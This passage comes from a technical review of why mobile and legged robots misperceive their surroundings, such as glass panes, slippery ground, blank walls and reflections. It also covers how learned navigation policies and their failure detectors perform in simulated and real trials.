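| Mapping error, such as a false wall | 10 |

In the last three rows, which make up two thirds of the failures, the relevant information was missing from the elevation map or recorded incorrectly. The map contained no measure of grip, and narrow obstacles fell between the points where the controller read it.

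The team had trained the controller in simulation with varied, conservative friction values, but the robot still slipped. This kind of training can make a robot more cautious everywhere, but it doesn't help the robot detect which bend is slippery. Jenelten and colleagues suggest giving the controller more of the camera's data. That could help on loose gravel, which usually looks different from packed earth, but it would probably help less where a slippery surface looks like a dry one.

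The trials also included an unplanned test of a distribution shift. Between April 8 and April 24, the trees along the trail came into leaf and the grasses flowered. The share of the robot's path that its software wrongly marked as impassable rose from 3% to 12%, and the median distance before a fall on the lower trail dropped from 77 to 25 metres. The team recorded new footage and retrained the camera model, and by May 8 the median had returned to 74 metres. They also changed how the software filled in unlabelled parts of the trail, so the new footage may not explain all of the improvement. Still, retraining seems to have helped with the leaves, whereas varied friction did not help with the gravel.

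New kinds of objects are harder to prepare for than new leaves. Jenelten and colleagues trained the same type of camera model on ordinary street scenes and tested it on 1,111 images of roads with lost cargo on them. It labelled 35% of the obstacle pixels as safe to drive on. Two standard models did worse, mislabelling 60% and 69% of them.

### Where a robot puts its feet

Legged robots can step over some ground that would trap a wheel, but they have to place each foot precisely. Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, tested a humanoid with depth cameras on a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones. It completed six of ten trials. Two failures began when a foot landed near the edge of a stone, and a third when a foot landed near the side edge of the stairs. In the fourth, the robot's load swung and unbalanced it. The robot's foot is 21 cm long and the stones were 25 cm,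 so even a centred step left only 2 cm at the toe and the heel, and an error that would hardly matter to a wheeled robot can make the humanoid fall.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulated course with stairs narrower than any in the training data. During training, they hid random parts of the sides of the camera images so that the robot would rely on the ground directly ahead. It completed all ten runs forwards and all ten backwards. When trained without this step, it completed two runs forwards and none backwards.

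Both versions finished training with a similar error, so testing them on familiar terrain would not have revealed that one of them would fail on narrow stairs. However, narrow stairs look different to a depth camera, and an easy change to the training images removed the problem in simulation.

### Glass, from Rhino to the bus shelters

Glass is a harder problem because it can produce the same reading as open space. Each surface of a clean pane reflects only about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, so most of the beam passes through and returns from whatever is behind the glass. When the beam hits at an angle, the reflected part bounces away from the scanner, as it would off a mirror. The scanner then measures the distance to the wall behind the pane, as it would through an open doorway. Software that looks for unusual readings won't find any, so the failure goes undetected until the robot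 hits the glass.

Rhino's developers dealt with this problem in May 1997, when the robot guided more than 2,000 visitors around the Deutsches Museum Bonn in six days. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that many exhibits stood in glass cases that the robot's cameras, laser and infrared sensors could not detect. Sonar was also unreliable because the glass was so smooth. Other exhibits stood on metal plates, many of which were too low for any of the robot's sensors to detect. Relying on contact to detect obstacles was a poor option because Rhino moved at up to 80 cm per second and could not stop instantly.

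An earlier guide robot from the same researchers had built its map from its own sensor data, and this worked well in their university building. In the museum, the same method would have missed the glass cases no matter how long the robot drove. The developers therefore started from a hand-made map that included the "invisible" obstacles and the stairs, and let the robot add things it could detect, such as stools that visitors had moved.

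A map helps a robot avoid a hazard only if the robot can locate itself on the map. *A Hybrid Collision Avoidance Method For Mobile Robots* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) describes a rule that makes a collision with an undetectable obstacle unlikely even when the robot's position is uncertain. Such a rule has to assume the worst plausible position. If a glass case could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 metres away, the robot should act as if it were 0.8 metres away, even though it will sometimes stop earlier than necessary.

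At times more than a hundred visitors surrounded Rhino and blocked most of its sensors, which made its position harder to estimate. The software therefore ignored readings that didn't support its current estimate. This worked in the museum, but such a filter could also reject the readings that would correct a wrong estimate. Some visitors blocked the robot's way to try to drive it out of the exhibition area, towards a staircase and other hazards that were not on its map. The CoBots' virtual corridors later protected them from glass.

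When the two delivery robots broke the Chicago bus shelters in 2026, robot developers had known for almost three decades about glass that robots cannot detect, although delivery robots rarely drive straight at a pane.

Rhino's experience is also a reason for caution about the ultrasonic sensor that Malakhi Hopkins is developing, because smooth glass can reflect sound away from the sensor. Tests of such a sensor should include panes at many angles to it.

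### Blank walls and shiny floors

A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance as Z = fB/δ, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses, and δ is the shift in pixels between the images. As *The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* notes, vision software may assume that surfaces are matte and have plenty of texture, and that nothing bends the light on its way to the camera. Engineers may not know all the assumptions their software makes.

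In *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance), Rabiee and Biswas (2019) tried to learn from data where these assumptions fail. A person drove a small wheeled robot for more than 1.4 km through several buildings and over asphalt, concrete and tile outdoors, in dry and wet conditions. The robot carried a stereo camera and a Kinect, a depth camera that served as the reference. At many points on the floor ahead, the researchers checked whether the stereo software agreed with the Kinect about whether there was an obstacle within 10 cm. They then trained a neural network to predict from a small patch of the image whether the stereo software would be right, miss an obstacle or report a false one.

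The network's average accuracy was about 90% on test drives it had not been trained on, and above 96% when it skipped the 30% of cases where its predictions were least certain. The training and test drives covered the same types of surface, so these figures measure accuracy in familiar conditions and don't show how well the network would work in a new kind of place.

Rabiee and Biswas divided the failures that the network predicted most confidently into two groups, one of reflections and glare and the other of dark strips at the bottom of walls. They also trained a second network for a different stereo program. In an example scene, both programs mistook a reflection on floor tiles for a hole. A lamp reflected in a shiny floor appears as far below the floor as the real lamp is above it, which would explain the mistake.

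One of the programs missed a blank wall in the same scene, while the other, which builds a full three-dimensional picture, detected it. The first program checks chosen points in space by testing whether they look alike in both images. Different patches of a blank wall look alike, so the program can probably mistake the wall for open floor. Both programs used the same camera, so the mistake came from the software, and fixing it didn't require a new sensor.

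IVOA depends on a reference sensor that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared sensing, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. If both sensors missed a glass door, the method would label the stereo software's output as correct and train the network to treat such output as reliable.

### When a robot misjudges its own movement

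The same visual conditions can also corrupt a robot's estimate of its position. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) hung plain bedsheets near the turns of narrow corridors and shone pocket torches at the camera of a wheeled research robot. The robot estimated its movement by tracking visual details from one image to the next. A blank sheet has few details to track, and the torches overexposed the camera's infrared depth sensor.

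When the robot's uncertainty about its position jumped, the software sent an image and a description of the event to a model that interprets pictures. The model identified a likely cause, which the software stored so the robot could avoid similar objects later. In the bedsheet test, this cut the average time the robot spent with a poor position estimate from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds. The share of matched details that were geometrically consistent rose from 28% to 45%.

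The times varied widely between runs, and the averages include only successful trials. Ravie and colleagues also relied on the software's own uncertainty rather than the robot's true position, so a blank wall that made the robot confident in a wrong position would not have counted as a problem. They give no comparable figures for the torches.

### Sorting collisions by cause

Researchers usually test hazards they already suspect, such as bedsheets. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) instead started from recorded failures. A vision-language model used images from before and after each failure to write a likely explanation, and a language model then grouped the explanations without predefined categories.

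One test used collisions from a simulated robot that drove through an office using a camera and a learned controller. The groups of failures included featureless surfaces, thin protruding objects and misjudged narrow gaps, and the test also identified glass doors as a cause. Researchers had already found several of these causes by hand, so the method can at least rediscover known weaknesses.

On a separate set of kitchen robot failures, the explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. It is therefore more certain that each group exists than how many failures belong in it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no single correct way to group failures, so automatic grouping doesn't settle what counts as a new kind of failure.

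The groups were useful for training. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in parts of the environment that resembled the known failures, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly reduced it only to 34%. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the retrained robot also did better in other buildings, so it is unclear whether it learned about featureless walls in general or only about those particular walls.

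A failure monitor that had been given descriptions of the groups was tested in a second building. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect monitor, fell from 77 to 50. The score of a monitor trained only on labelled collisions fell from 79 to 22. The descriptions evidently helped in the new building, but the monitor still performed much worse there than in the first.

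### What would remove each misperception

More training data can help only if the hazard and safe ground produce different sensor readings. If a glass pane and an open doorway give the same laser reading, any software that uses only that reading has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one. A camera image of the pane may show a frame, a handle or a reflection, which a model can learn to recognise.

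| Misperception | Assumption that fails | More data | Another sensor | A map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed drop | The ground continues where no beam lands | Little help if the drop is out of view | A higher or downward-facing sensor | Works for fixed stairs and ledges |
| Plants mapped as walls | Everything below the highest point is solid | Can help software recognise plants | A camera | Little help, because plants grow |
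| Slippery or soft ground | Shape shows whether a wheel can cross | Helps if the surface looks different | A camera, or a check for wheel slip | Works for carpet, less for snow or mud |
| Glass taken for open space | The nearest surface returns the light | No help with a laser alone; can help with a camera | Sonar, at some angles | Works for panes on the map |
| Blank wall taken for floor | Every patch of a surface looks distinctive | Can help, as can different stereo software | A laser scanner | Works for permanent walls |
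| Reflection taken for a hole | Surfaces are matte | Can help, because glare is visible | A sensor that doesn't rely on the same reflection | Little help, because reflections move with the robot |
| Sunlight disrupting a depth camera | Only the camera's own infrared light matters | Can teach the robot to distrust the reading, but not recover it | A sensor that tolerates sunlight | Can replace missing readings of fixed objects only |

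In all seven cases, the misperception follows from an assumption built into a sensor or its software. Engineers can therefore predict many of these failures before deploying a robot, even if they can't predict where it will meet the hazard. They can't predict failures caused by assumptions nobody has noticed, but sorting real failures by cause is one way to find those assumptions.

Mapping a hazard helps less when the robot locates itself with the same sensors that miss it, as on the CoBots' glass-walled bridge. A map of the glass is therefore safest when the robot can locate itself another way, such as by ceiling markers.

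## Tests of learned robot policies and of failure detectors

Most robots in the long deployments navigated with a stored map and a hand-written planner. Many newer robots use a learned policy that turns camera images directly into movement. A policy without a map can't lose its position on one, and it contains no explicit rule like the CoBots' assumption that only humans block corridors. But when a hand-written planner finds no route, it returns an error, which can trigger a recovery or a call for help. A policy always produces an action, and in an unfamiliar scene its steering command looks like any other.

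In 2023, Google researchers reported an early large trial of learned policies in working offices. Over two years, 23 robots learned to sort rubbish at waste stations in three buildings, collecting 9,527 hours of experience. The final policy sorted about 84% of objects correctly. A robot that gets one item in six wrong can still leave the bins cleaner than it found them, but the same error rate would be disastrous for a robot that has to stop at the top of a staircase.

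Newer tests cover harder tasks, but they last minutes instead of months, and many take place in simulation.

### Simulated sidewalks

*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared nine policies in a simulator. Software generated most of the streets, and the team scanned the rest from real ones. On the longest routes, which totalled 36.5 km, each policy steered a four-wheeled delivery robot using one camera. Whenever the robot hit something, left the sidewalk or froze, the test counted a failure and moved the robot to the nearest point on its route.

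The best policy was a version of openpilot, a free driver-assistance program for cars, which the team had retrained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving. It failed 0.68 times per 100 metres in the generated streets. At that rate, a person would have to take over about 13.6 times during a 2,000-metre food delivery, or once every two minutes at the policy's average speed.

This figure can't be read as the failure rate of a commercial fleet. A delivery robot receives directions, but Liu and colleagues withheld the route from the policies so that those designed to follow one would have no advantage. The policies also had no map, laser scanner or remote operator. In one respect the test was easier than a real delivery, because the simulator waited for each policy to finish computing before anything moved. Coco's crash record doesn't rule out that its software fails this often, because remote operators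 may correct mistakes, but *SidewalkBench* provides no evidence that it does.

The comparison between policies is more reliable because they all faced the same situations. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of the four policies trained on sidewalk recordings dealt correctly with simulated pedestrians.

| Policy | Hours of sidewalk training | Person standing in the way | Person overtaking | Person crossing its path | Person walking straight at it | Crosswalk with people | Stop gesture |
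|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 50 | 31 | 94 | 65 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S2E | 100 | 63 | 80 | 47 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| FlowPilot | 300 | 60 | 74 | 20 | 41 | 14 | 0 |
| openpilot, retrained | 1,000 | 83 | 95 | 35 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The simulator timed these encounters to force a reaction. A pedestrian crossing from the side, for example, walked at the speed that would cause a collision if the robot kept going. Real pedestrians often give way, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be on a real street. They still show a weakness in ordinary situations, since people routinely walk towards delivery robots.

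More training data did not reliably remove this weakness. The policy trained on 1,000 hours of recordings handled oncoming pedestrians worse than those trained on 100 and 300 hours, although the policies also differ in design. One possible reason is that the people who drove the robots for the recordings seldom had to give way, so the extra hours added few useful examples.

When the retrained openpilot failed against an oncoming pedestrian, it nearly always hit the person. Hand-programmed robots in offices and care homes more often failed by stopping, because their route was blocked or their bumper was pressed. This is the clearest difference between the two kinds of robot, but it comes partly from safety equipment that is separate from the software. Engineers could also fit a robot that runs a learned policy with a laser scanner that stops its wheels when something gets too close.

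Liu and colleagues then trained FlowPilot on simulated examples of its two worst situations, with a planner supplying the correct actions. Its success rate at crosswalks rose from 14% to 69% in simulation and from 0% to 40% in a small real-world test. For stop gestures, it rose from 0% to 49% in simulation and to 50% in the real world. The policy could evidently learn to handle both situations, at least in part, once someone had identified them and produced examples.

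### A real sidewalk

MIMIC had the least sidewalk training of the four policies, and its developers tried to get more out of that training. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with 50 hours of recordings from people driving Coco's robots remotely. Good drivers rarely stray onto the grass, so the recordings rarely show how to get back to the sidewalk, and a policy that copies them is prone to compounding error.

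He and colleagues manufactured the missing examples. Their software estimated the distance to everything in a video and turned the scene into a cloud of coloured points. It then shifted the camera's path by

Δ(τ) = α·sin(πτ/T),

where τ is the time since the start of the clip, T is the clip's length and α is the largest shift. The shift begins at zero, peaks halfway through and returns to zero. From the point cloud, the software drew what the camera would have seen along the shifted path. During training, the policy receives the images from the start of the clip, while the robot is drifting, and learns to predict the rest of the path, which ends back on the original line. Unlike DAgger, this method reuses old recordings and needs no new labels from an expert.

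The team tested MIMIC by day and by night on real routes of 20 to 400 metres, with a pedestrian crossing the robot's path twice on each route. On the 400-metre route, an operator had to intervene four times with MIMIC. CityWalker, a policy trained on online videos, needed 19 interventions, and 11 after retraining on the same sidewalk recordings.

He and colleagues don't report how many runs these counts cover. If each count comes from a single run, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 4 versus 19 in only about one in 400 comparisons, but a gap as large as 4 versus 11 in about one in eight. The result is therefore good evidence that MIMIC beats the original CityWalker, but weaker evidence that the manufactured examples caused the improvement.

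Across all routes, MIMIC avoided the crossing pedestrian in 76% of encounters, fairly close to its 65% in the simulator. Its simulated success rate with oncoming pedestrians was only 3%, so it might have scored much lower if the pedestrian had walked straight at the robot.

### Long tasks and accumulated error

Success rates fall further when a robot has to drive around and handle objects in one long task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a simulated kitchen robot that succeeded at 80% of short, single tasks. It succeeded only 19 times in 100 attempts at tasks that combined 2 to 15 steps in different parts of the kitchen.

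Part of this drop is expected because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds independently 80% of the time, a task with H steps succeeds with probability 0.8^H, which is 64% for two steps, 33% for five and 4% for fifteen. The predicted average over the study's 20 tasks is 41%. On this estimate, accumulated error explains 39 of the 61 percentage points lost. The success rate per step would have to be about 64% instead of 80% to produce the observed 19%.

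The other 22 points are not all due to distribution shift. Wang and colleagues reviewed the 81 failed attempts and identified the earliest mistake in each that the robot never corrected:

- In 17 attempts, the language model that planned the steps chose a wrong target or lost track of what the robot had already done. Short tasks need hardly any planning, so the 80% figure did not measure this ability.
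- In 21, the robot had trouble driving or stopped in a poor position, often where its arm could not work properly. This is closer to a shift, because the robot put its own arm into an unfamiliar starting position.
- In 43, the robot mishandled an object, which can also happen in a short task.

The planner could repeat failed steps, which should have raised the success rate above 41%. The loss that independent errors can't explain is therefore probably larger than 22 points.

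An experiment supports the idea that poor positioning caused some of the failures. Wang and colleagues left the policy unchanged but added software that measured the distance to the target and moved the robot's base if necessary. With two planning aids already in place, this raised the success rate from 29% to 40%. Of the 15 attempts that newly succeeded, 11 had previously failed because of driving or positioning. In those cases, the arm's skill was apparently good enough once the robot stood in a suitable place.

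With a final correction for the position of the robot's hand, the success rate reached 47%, and 49% in kitchen layouts that the team had not used during development. On a real two-armed robot, the aids raised successes from 5 to 13 out of 20, though on only two tasks.

### How a failure detector works

A learned policy generally gives no signal when it makes a mistake, so researchers add a failure detector. The detector scores how unusual the robot's situation is. If the score exceeds a threshold based on normal runs, the robot stops, tries to recover or asks for help.

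The score can describe the input or the action. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, score the input. During training, their policy learns to summarise each camera image as a set of bell curves that stay close to a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An unfamiliar image tends to produce curves further from the standard. A curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

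to the score, which is zero for a perfect match. If σ is 1, a mean of 0.2 adds only 0.02, while a mean of 3 adds 4.5.

Sentinel, the monitor presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, scores the policy's actions. It works with policies that plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few, then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may hit it. But two randomly sampled plans can differ even when nothing is wrong, because a policy may have several good options. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time, measures how much the whole set differs from the previous one, and adds up the differences over the run.

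Engineers set the threshold using recorded runs in which the robot succeeded. Sentinel uses the 95th percentile of those runs' total scores, so about 5% of new normal runs should exceed it. Unlike IVOA, Sentinel and InFeR don't need examples of failure.

A 5% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when failures are rare. Suppose a hospital robot makes 100 trips a day, one of which fails, and its detector catches every failure. The 99 normal trips will cause about five false alarms, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Staff who keep walking over to a robot that is working properly may soon ignore its alarms.

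Engineers can raise the threshold, but they need more recordings to know where to set it, and the detector will miss more real failures. If they set it at the highest score from M normal trips, the next normal trip has a 1 in (M + 1) chance of exceeding it, as long as conditions stay the same. To limit false alarms to one a month, or about one in 3,000 trips, they need roughly a month of normal trips. By then the hospital may have rearranged a ward, and safe trips may score higher than any in the recordings.

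### Two detectors on real robots

In Sentinel's real-world test, a mobile robot had to push a chair into place. The threshold was set from ten successful runs, and the test itself consisted of ten successes and ten failures. The monitor that compares plans caught eight of the failures. A second monitor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check from video whether the robot was making progress, caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised a false alarm in one of the ten successful test runs.

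With such small numbers, the detector could still miss up to 26% of failures, and its false-alarm rate could be from 0.3% to 45%. For the hospital robot, that would mean between one false alarm every four days and 44 a day. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so the second monitor was useful for a robot that had stalled but too slow to prevent a collision.

In a simulated test, two robot arms had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and their policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with familiar ones raised a false alarm in every successful run. Detectors that compared the policy's plans raised one in 3% to 15% of successful runs, depending on how they measured the difference between plans. An out-of-distribution image is therefore weak evidence of a coming failure if the policy can often succeed despite it.

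InFeR also selects a response after an alarm. It traces the high score back to the parts of the image that caused it. If the unusual part is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise, the robot retraces its latest movements. If several attempts fail, it asks for help.

Wang and colleagues tested InFeR on a four-legged robot whose policy was trained on 30 hours of driving along clear paths. They ran 20 trials in each situation, introducing the problem about eight seconds into each trial. For comparison, they repeated the trials with responses chosen at random.

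| Situation | Correct response | Detected | Handled correctly | Handled with random responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Clutter with a way out | Recover | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Recover | 18 | 17 | 11 |

Locating the problem in the image helped whenever it mattered which way the robot moved next. In clutter, InFeR sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the spot it had just left. With a second policy, which navigated using pictures of its destination, InFeR detected the same share of moving obstacles but handled only 14 of 20.

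The robot also completed a 300-metre route through a plaza and a park without an intervention, recovering from clutter, a corner and a railing. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as one intervention per 100 metres, which is about MIMIC's rate on its 400-metre route.

The researchers chose all the situations in these trials, so the results don't show how InFeR would handle ones they hadn't thought of. InFeR's score also depends on the policy's summary of the image, so it can miss a clean glass pane that the policy summarises as an open path.

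### Learning from failures after deployment

Recorded failures can also be used for training. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find the earliest mistake in videos of failed runs. The software then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the conditions that seem to have caused the failure. It adapts movements from earlier successful runs to these new scenes and trains the policy on the results. The policy is then trained further by trial and error in the simulator before it returns to the robot.

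Yu and colleagues tested this on four table-top tasks with a real robot arm, under conditions where the original policy had often failed. The success rates are averages over 20 trials per task.

| Training after the failures | Familiar conditions | Conditions that had caused failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 26% |
| One hour of new human demonstrations | 91% | 71% |
| Simulation with broad random changes | 88% | 78% |
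| F4R | 94% | 90% |

The methods in the last two rows had the same amount of simulated practice, so the gap between 78% and 90% suggests that focusing on observed failures helps. The process can also be repeated. Over three rounds, the robot improved at stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%.

These were slightly unfamiliar conditions, such as a different layout, different lighting, extra objects on the table or a drawer at a new angle. The robot still did the same tasks, so its old movements remained useful. With the drawer at a new angle, the original policy never closed it, while the retrained one succeeded in 85% of trials.

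A new kind of event is harder, because there may be no earlier success to adapt. When Yu and colleagues left out such successes and let the policy learn in the simulator mainly by trial and error, its success rate in the difficult conditions rose from 26% to only 33%, because it seldom succeeded by chance. If a robot met a barricade of boxes for the first time, its recordings might contain no example of what to do. Someone would have to decide whether it should wait, turn back or call for help, and then produce examples, much as Liu and colleagues did for stop gestures.

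The diagnosis step could also miss some of the changes that matter in long deployments. Within two attempts, the vision-language model correctly identified the stage and cause of 74 of 80 failures. The other six all involved a slightly shifted camera or a change in lighting, both of which are likely over months of use.

### How far more data can go

Liu and colleagues retrained openpilot on different amounts of sidewalk driving and measured its failures on the long simulated routes. Their results support the view that more data will remove most failures.

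| Hours of sidewalk driving | Failures per 100 metres |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.57 |
| 100 | 2.59 |
| 300 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 |

Ten times as much data cut the failure rate by a factor of 3.3 on average. The type of data also mattered. ViNT, a policy trained on general navigation recordings, failed about 25 times per 100 metres, but 1.24 times after retraining on 300 hours of sidewalk driving.

Wang and colleagues' kitchen tests support the same conclusion. A model from Xiaomi, trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, succeeded at 44% of the long tasks without the added planning and positioning aids. None of the other five models that worked without a separate planner got above 15%.

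If the sidewalk trend continued, reducing failures to one per 2,000-metre delivery would take about 150,000 hours of driving data, which a fleet of 10,000 robots driving ten hours a day could record in two days. Reducing them to one per 100 km would take about 260 million hours, or about seven years for the same fleet. This is a rough projection from four simulated results, but it suggests that a large company could collect enough data to remove most of the failures this test measures.

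*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* argues that deployed robots will eventually fail, however much data they learn from, because everyday surroundings are endlessly varied and keep changing. Variety is the weaker reason, because in an unchanging world a growing fleet would meet more and more of the rare situations, and its failure rate could keep falling for a long time. Change is harder to overcome because it can make old recordings misleading. The sidewalk trend can't show the effect of change, since Liu and colleagues tested every version of the policy in the same simulated world.

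A policy can also have gaps despite many hours of training. The policy with the most training had the lowest failure rate on long routes but handled oncoming pedestrians and stop gestures poorly. Targeted examples helped with gestures, and they helped Yu and colleagues' robot arm more than broad variation did. More data will therefore probably remove many recurring failures, especially if engineers choose it to address them. It offers less protection against events that have only just become possible, such as a new type of vehicle appearing on the sidewalk.

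How much this matters depends on whether new kinds of failure appear faster than a fleet can learn to handle them. An operator could estimate this with Good's method by calculating, after each retraining, the share of recent failures that were the only ones of their kind. If that share stayed high while the total number of failures fell, unfamiliar events would make up more of the remaining failures.

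### From minutes to months

At the best policy's average speed, *SidewalkBench*'s long routes would take about eight and a half hours in total, and MIMIC's longest real route would take less than six minutes. Tests this short can compare two policies, but they leave out much of what went wrong in the long deployments.

Ordinary faults take time to appear, as the walking inspection robot's heat-related bug did. A slow processor would not affect the score in *SidewalkBench*, because the simulator waits for the policy.

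Surroundings also change between tests, as the Zurich bike trail did when its trees grew leaves. People change how they react to a robot too, and may get annoyed by its noise after a month or start blocking it for fun. Tests that instruct pedestrians to cross the robot's path don't capture these changes.

Earlier test results also may not apply to a policy after it is retrained. When Yu and colleagues left the original real-world recordings out of the retraining, the success rate in familiar conditions was 85% instead of 94%. A company that updates its robots every week would therefore need to keep retesting them in situations they already handled well.

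A longer trial could separate these effects. Researchers could send two robots along the same route every week for a year, one with an unchanged policy and one with a regularly retrained policy, while an independent observer recorded changes along the route. If only the unchanged policy got worse as the route changed, retraining would be compensating for the changes. If both got worse, the researchers would have to check for worn parts and other ordinary faults before attributing the decline to changes along the route.
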